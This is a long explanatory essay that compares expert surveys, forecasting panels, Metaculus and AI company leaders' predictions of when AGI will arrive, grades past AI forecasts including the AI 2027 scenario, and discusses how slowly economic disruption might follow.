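Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as versions of one and weight them equally. His method of combining answers gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range does not show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

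### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The results are newer than the often-quoted forecast of 2047, but the researchers answered when OpenAI's first reasoning models were about three months old and METR had not yet published its time horizons.

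The median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026. Many respondents would presumably give earlier dates for other milestones today, but we can only guess how much earlier, because AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in most of the work that HLMI includes.

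### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in opinion more closely. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events.

Most of its questions concern events that anyone can check. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the example of when self-driving cars will account for 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. AGI is harder to check. For the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

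- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding, because a single occupation that remained too hard for AI would delay AGI. In other respects the definition is easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives a different definition in a footnote, based on top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

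The experts' reported median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. This is approximate, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

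The forecasters also have to predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That could be years after a system meets the definition, since respected researchers already disagree about whether AGI is here. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so the forecasters have to imagine a panel that probably won't exist in 2050.

In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description when the time came. Those percentages aren't probabilities, because someone who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect 30% of their colleagues to judge it differently. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's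 "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) adds that even the "slow" description came close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no suitable option. The newer question avoids both problems by asking for the probability of a single event.

### How experts and superforecasters differ

Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. Like the experts, they gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median date if it arrives was 2047. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

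In 2022, 33 superforecasters in an earlier project gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The LEAP answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions differ, and the older one included robotics, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in opinion.

A better comparison comes from 264 people whom the institute asked in both mid-2025 and 2026 to rate how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters started out more sceptical, but their average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, compared with a rise from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts.

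On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 in importance by 2040, but the chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20% on the figures above. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians. The experts may also think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without mastering every office job, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued collections of narrower systems could.

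### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish a forecast and change it at any time. It combines the forecasts into a community forecast and scores people once the outcome is known. The community forecast can therefore change within days of a new model's release, whereas AI Impacts took almost two years to publish its latest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

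The site's main AGI question requires one system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic equipment
- score highly on exam questions from many subjects
- solve most programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews

Today's models would probably do well on the exam questions and the programming, but the model car task could delay the date even if AI had already taken over most office work. The question is too easy in other respects. 80,000 Hours points out that it doesn't test long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

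Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. The AI Impacts survey has the opposite problem, since most of its respondents have barely considered when AGI will arrive. Avoiding both problems is hard because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to think about its timing. Their early dates could reflect better knowledge or just the belief that drew them to the subject.

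Scoring also gives forecasters less reason to be careful about AGI dates than about short-term questions. Someone who predicts 2031 won't learn how accurate they were for years, and may have stopped using the site by then.

### Where "five to twenty years" comes from

The claim that AGI is 5 to 20 years away became widespread in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton gave that range in May but said he didn't have much confidence in it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gave the same range for superhuman AI with much more certainty, calling it a 95% confidence interval.

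Both had expected human-level AI to take much longer. Their change of mind attracted attention because they had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and because Hinton had just left Google and could speak without representing a company.

Hinton's range of "5 to 20 years" runs from 2028 to 2043 when counted from May 2023. People often repeat it without counting from that year. It would run from 2031 to 2046 if counted from December 2026, so anyone who says "5 to 20 years" today is predicting a later arrival than Hinton did. The original range includes Hassabis's current dates and the Metaculus median, but not the LEAP median.

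### What the heads of AI companies say

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his estimate earlier that year was three to five years, and that other outlets quote longer periods from speeches in the same year. In 2025 he had said five to ten years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His definition of AGI is one of the strictest in use.

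Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. That puts the deadline between January 2027 and January 2028, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sam Altman had also predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. By September 2026 he was calling AGI an irrelevant marketing term, while OpenAI's president said that the AGI era had begun, so the company no longer had a predicted date that anyone could test.

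Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that prediction as missed.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Company leaders have a reason to give early dates. They need tens of billions of dollars for chips and data centres, and investors are more likely to provide it if they think a technology that could do most office work is close. Early dates also help with hiring. The Economist, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspects that people make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". Amodei (2024) acknowledged in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies praising their technology "can come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason for talking more about the risks.

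But early dates also give governments a reason to regulate a company, and they embarrass the person who predicted them if they turn out to be wrong. Some evidence also suggests that companies don't always exaggerate. Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was lower than METR's, even though the company was about to sell shares. Sceptics can have incentives too. Yann LeCun's new company is betting more than a billion dollars that language models won't lead to human-level AI.

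The short forecasts from leaders of AGI companies may owe more to who chooses to start such companies than to a wish to promote them. A person who thought AGI was 50 years away would be unlikely to found a company to build it, so most people who run these companies will sincerely expect it soon, and their sincerity is only weak evidence that they are right.

Company leaders see models months before the public does, along with the results of experiments that are never published. This gives them an advantage over outsiders in forecasting the next year or two. It helps much less in predicting how long the last obstacles will take to overcome, since nobody has yet seen a system that has overcome them.

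Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts using their recent record. Over the 18 months to October 2026, things they expected within six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Todd's rule comes from much shorter predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones, but it is more reasonable than either believing the leaders completely or ignoring them.

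People with nothing to sell have also given early dates. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to slow down, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Croxton (2026) reported that month in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A desire for investment can't explain these forecasts, but people who campaign about a danger may also be inclined to think it is near.

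### The forecasts together

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Median, or range where none exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| The same researchers, both questions combined (Adamczewski) | October 2023 | HLMI or FAOL | 2073 |
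| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI, with a test of robotics in the main question | 2031 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, as judged by the panel | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Hinton | May 2023 | AGI | 2028 to 2043 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to January 2028 |
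| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to answer about either HLMI or FAOL, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI, yet their dates were 69 years apart. The latest date in the table is therefore poor evidence that anyone expects AI to progress slowly. Without the FAOL answers and the combined figure that includes them, the medians run from about 2028 to 2057.

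The remaining spread of nearly 30 years is harder to explain by differences in definition, because the forecasters with the strictest definitions often give the earliest dates. Hassabis requires AGI to have every human cognitive ability and expects it by 2029. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The LEAP experts' definition requires only that a system beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, yet they expect it at least 20 years later. If all three used the same definition, their forecasts would probably be even further apart.

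The LEAP question has extra requirements that can push the date back, since the system has to be on sale at a limited price and most of the panel has to agree that it counts as AGI. The experts also answered six months before the AI Futures Project made its November forecast, and AI progressed quickly in between. Even if these differences account for five to seven years, which seems generous, a gap of at least 13 years remains.

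People also disagree when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

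The LEAP answers suggest that the disagreement is about how soon AI's progress in software engineering will extend to other professions. The experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, but their earliest median forecast for AGI is 2050. The superforecasters put 19 years between the same two milestones. Both groups expect rapid progress in software engineering but doubt that other professions will follow soon. The AI Futures Project expects them to follow quickly, because it thinks that AI good enough at software will take over AI research and then quickly learn everything else.

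## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Some people expect AGI before 2030 and others expect it around 2050, and past forecasts might help a reader choose between these views. The best-known forecasts of the 1960s were far too early. Many recent forecasts have been too late, but hardly any of those were about AGI itself.

### The optimists of the 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the originals of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser adds that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as those that involve rough ground or dealing with customers face to face. Even so, Simon expected machines to have the technical ability to do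 any job by about 1980, and they didn't. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

In an even more famous forecast, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains other errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. His 1967 book is safer evidence, and in it he expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

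These men made bolder forecasts than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. Neural networks fit that description reasonably well. Muehlhauser also finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, so the joke that AI has always been twenty years away is wrong about the 1970s and 1980s.

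### A study of 95 predictions, and its errors

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and were probably repeating old mistakes. They also tested whether forecasters tend to expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little sign of it.

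Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, five people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong agreed and re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field instead.

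| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions after duplicates and doubtful entries are removed. Among those made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though each group is small. Much of this gap may come from self-selection. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that self-selection can make a group's median about two decades earlier.

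AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted that AI would arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005 the failures would consist of two 10-year predictions for every 20-year one and no 30-year predictions, because short predictions fail first. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter on average than the full set. If the two sets look the same, later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

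Predictions from before and after 2000 give similar waiting times for AGI, which could mean that forecasters learned little from the years in between. AI Impacts regards this as weak evidence that they failed to learn, since a sensible person who sees nothing happen for ten years may still think AGI is about as far off as before.

### What the failures imply for "within twenty years"

If AGI does not yet exist, every forecast whose date has passed was wrong, however skilled the forecaster. Many forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's cluster have not yet reached their dates. For someone writing in 2012, 16 to 25 years ahead meant 2028 to 2037, which is well within the range now under debate.

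The number of years without AGI is better evidence than the number of failed forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success after a run of failures. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, and after 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 72 for the next year, 7% for the next five years and 22% for the next twenty. The rule ignores everything known about AI, so it is only a starting point. But it suggests that the record of failure alone is not enough reason to dismiss "within twenty years" as absurd. A forecaster who thinks AGI is likely within five years needs evidence about the technology to justify most of that confidence.

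Many of the old forecasts had no such evidence. Some were based on a feeling, and others assumed that AI would follow once computers matched the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala object that that assumption holds only if AGI requires nothing but "grind", their word for steady, predictable effort. If it also requires new insights, nobody can predict when they will come. Today's forecasters can measure the grind much better, but they still have to assume that the remaining insights will come in time.

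Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an unpredictable insight. They doubted that mathematicians were close to a proof, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 14 years later, in November 2026.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, roughly 28 years later than it happened. In 2025, Todd gave only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such results. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Insights can evidently arrive much earlier than experts expect, as well as much later.

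In October 2026, Todd compared other forecasts with what had happened. He had made his own forecasts in August 2025, when he joined the LEAP panel. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses programming contest problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
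| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

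Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster's error was even larger than his. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better.

He blames his errors on two habits. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older one, and the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a model's score on a hard test doubles from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress can later take it from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect something closer to 12%.

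Revenue is the exception in Todd's record. He predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate roughly tripled in a year, to over $40 billion in August. If the two companies' combined $100 billion in July kept tripling each year, it would reach only about $160 billion by the end of December. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now.

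Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on the period and measures he chose. Six years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked experts about 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress.

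Forecasts for 2025 alone also had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, forecasters expected a best score of 88%, and the actual best was 81%. They expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. A forecaster who graded her own predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence had also guessed somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue.

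The large underestimates of AI progress come mainly from forecasts about 2026, especially in mathematics and programming. Forecasters were slow to recognise the latest acceleration, but they have not always underestimated progress.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives figures for particular months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario.

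In the scenario, the leading company's value rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking six months instead of two, so its pace was about a third of the predicted one. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

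The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%, whereas weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* concern compute, which they consider a less direct measure of AI's abilities. The result for time horizons depends just as much on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their old model that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

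Uplift was the hardest to grade. One of the scenario's authors explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift's score was very low mostly because the group revised its estimate of the starting point. For example, if the group first thought uplift was 1.3 in early 2025, then decided it had been 1.1 and had since risen to 1.3, a comparison with the original estimate would show no progress even though uplift had grown a good deal.

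*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that by August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. AI progressed quickly in those months, but the group had also dropped its older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out badly. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping them.

The group uses the pace to adjust its dates. In the scenario, the automation of coding begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months (December 2027), at 75% it would take 28 (August 2027), and at 90% it would take 23 (March 2027). These dates assume a constant pace, but the group's estimates show that it can change quickly. Uplift, or AI's contribution to research speed, was among the weakest categories in both gradings, but in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was ahead of the scenario.

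Some of the scenario's political predictions fared worse. It predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies' work by the middle of 2026, but the group sees no sign of that. It also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group now estimates a lead of two months at most.

The authors' most likely year was 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues note that their medians were later, so a pace below 100% does not show that they were too optimistic. Lifland's median for an AI slightly stronger than an Automated Coder was 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the group's change of mind. However, the group's dates did move later during 2025.

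### Company leaders' misses

AI Forecast Ledger grades well-known public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of 11, and only one had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google DeepMind model did so that July. The four misses were all predictions that something would happen sooner than it did:

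- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to outperform radiologists by about 2021.

Musk's prediction is the clearest failure. GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, could not form lasting memories, which every healthy adult can do. Altman's is harder to grade because he used the word "may", which no outcome could have contradicted. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), he wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first agents join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish gives him four out of ten because agents existed but few companies saw much difference, while the Ledger counts the prediction as a plain miss.

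Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% from 2014 to 2023, and there is still a shortage, so his advice was bad. The Ledger tests whether radiologists lost their jobs, but Hinton's forecast was about who would read scans better, and the number of jobs does not show whether he was right about that.

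Todd found that leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, which seems to conflict with this list. One reason is that the Ledger is a selection of the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the most extreme. Five cases are also too few to establish much, since one success in five is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as unsettled. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall far behind.

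### Whose AGI dates the record supports

Most of these scorers have a stake in the result. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, graded himself. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts. Their willingness to publish embarrassing figures is reassuring. Anyone can check the benchmark scores, but the choice of which forecasts to grade is harder to check.

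There are also fewer independent successes than there appear to be. Time horizons and scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose partly because companies trained models to reason through problems with checkable answers, so someone who foresaw that development would have done well on all three.

The outcome of an earlier forecast helps a reader choose between forecasters only if they disagreed about that outcome. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance that a model would pass 90% on FrontierMath in 2026, another gave 3%, and a model did pass. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by ten to one on questions about mathematics benchmarks. If both had given 30% and disagreed only about how soon AI could run a hospital, the result would be no reason to prefer either.

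Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point about the AI Futures Project's November forecast, arguing that the findings concern only the automation of AI research, while people who forecast late dates usually expect the delay to come after that automation.

Judging by past forecasts, people who extend the recent fast trend are likely to predict the next year or two of progress in programming and mathematics better than survey respondents and superforecasters. The LEAP experts' median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, but AI may reach that level sooner. If the 80% horizon was about 5.4 hours in November 2026, as a fifth of METR's 27 hours would imply, it should pass eight hours early in 2027 even at the older, slower rate of growth.

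That would be a large error, but if the experts were wrong only about software, their median date for AGI would move only from 2050 to 2047. Almost no resolved forecast bears on how quickly AI will master other professions. The most relevant is Hinton's prediction about radiologists. It gives some support to the experts who expect a long delay, but it covers a single profession, and the Ledger graded it on jobs rather than on AI's ability.

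## How quickly economic disruption would follow

Knowing when AI will be able to do a job is not enough to predict when the job will disappear. Projections show the number of radiologists growing for decades. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation at the World Bank, that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at anything in particular. A technology changes the economy as it spreads from a first working version to routine use, a process called diffusion that can take decades.

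### What has to happen first

An AI that usually succeeds may save less work than its success rate suggests. Suppose it does a task that would take an employee an hour, but the employee needs 20 minutes to check each result and has to redo one task in ten. The employee then spends an average of 26 minutes per task, so the AI saves 57% of the employee's time, not 90%. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the AI saves no time. Its usefulness also depends on how serious its mistakes are. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan observes that AI agents that write research reports are more useful than agents that shop, because shopping agents take real actions that are costly to get wrong.

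AI also has to be cheap enough. OpenAI's median researcher used AI in October at a rate that would cost about $600,000 a year, far more than most office workers earn. If the price of the same work fell threefold a year, in line with recent gains in algorithms, it would be below $70,000 after two years. A shortage of chips could keep prices higher. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate is that an AI worker needs roughly the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could therefore run about 1.5 million AI workers. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as six million people with 40-hour weeks, or about 4% of the US labour force. The estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

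Firms then have to change who does what, who checks it and what they sell. In medicine and law, they also need regulators' permission and someone to accept liability for errors. Work outside the office may need robots, laboratories or new buildings, which take time to construct even if AI designs them for free.

### How electricity changed factories

The standard historical example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors reached half of factory power in the early 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened.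 Productivity growth was five percentage points faster from 1919 to 1929 than before.

The delay came mainly from how factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power to every machine. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes required a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money.

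An office that uses AI to write the same reports for the same meetings resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. The motor saved only a little coal, however, while an AI that can replace an employee saves a salary from the first month, before anyone redesigns the office. Firms would therefore have a stronger reason to adopt AGI quickly than factory owners had to adopt electricity.

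### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They consider AI important, and use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage between the invention of a new method and its effect on the economy. Narayanan's presentation sets out the stages.

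| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with built-in AI | Uplift studies | Products are less reliable than demonstrations |
| Early adoption | Individuals use AI to make simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
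| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Most of the evidence for early AGI, including METR's time horizons, concerns invention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster invention does little to speed up adaptation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They also warn that AI may not help much where people compete. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to do more work, neither client gains.

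Deployment gives people access to a technology, while diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, because people had been slow to learn which model to pick. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows how quickly a barrier to diffusion can fall.

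Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would shorten the lag much. Laws, institutions and customers' habits lie outside an AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research makes that concession more important than it was in 2025.

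In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of economic disruption will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They announce a research organisation, STABL, to pursue this position, and plan to measure progress towards AI self-improvement regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

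The essay puts more emphasis on removing bottlenecks. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who ignore the trials and people who think the trials settle the question. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators might work differently. On this view, the lag is partly a political choice, and a country could shorten it by reforming its institutions.

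### The case for a shorter lag

Narayanan and Kapoor cited AI tools for high-stakes predictions, such as one for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project objects that an institution must buy and install such tools and train staff to use them, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot. It thinks the pace of change will depend much more on the boldest users than on the most cautious.

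The two groups cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys asked different questions, so a doctor who once used a chatbot to check a drug dose could count in one and not the other. Neither figure measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

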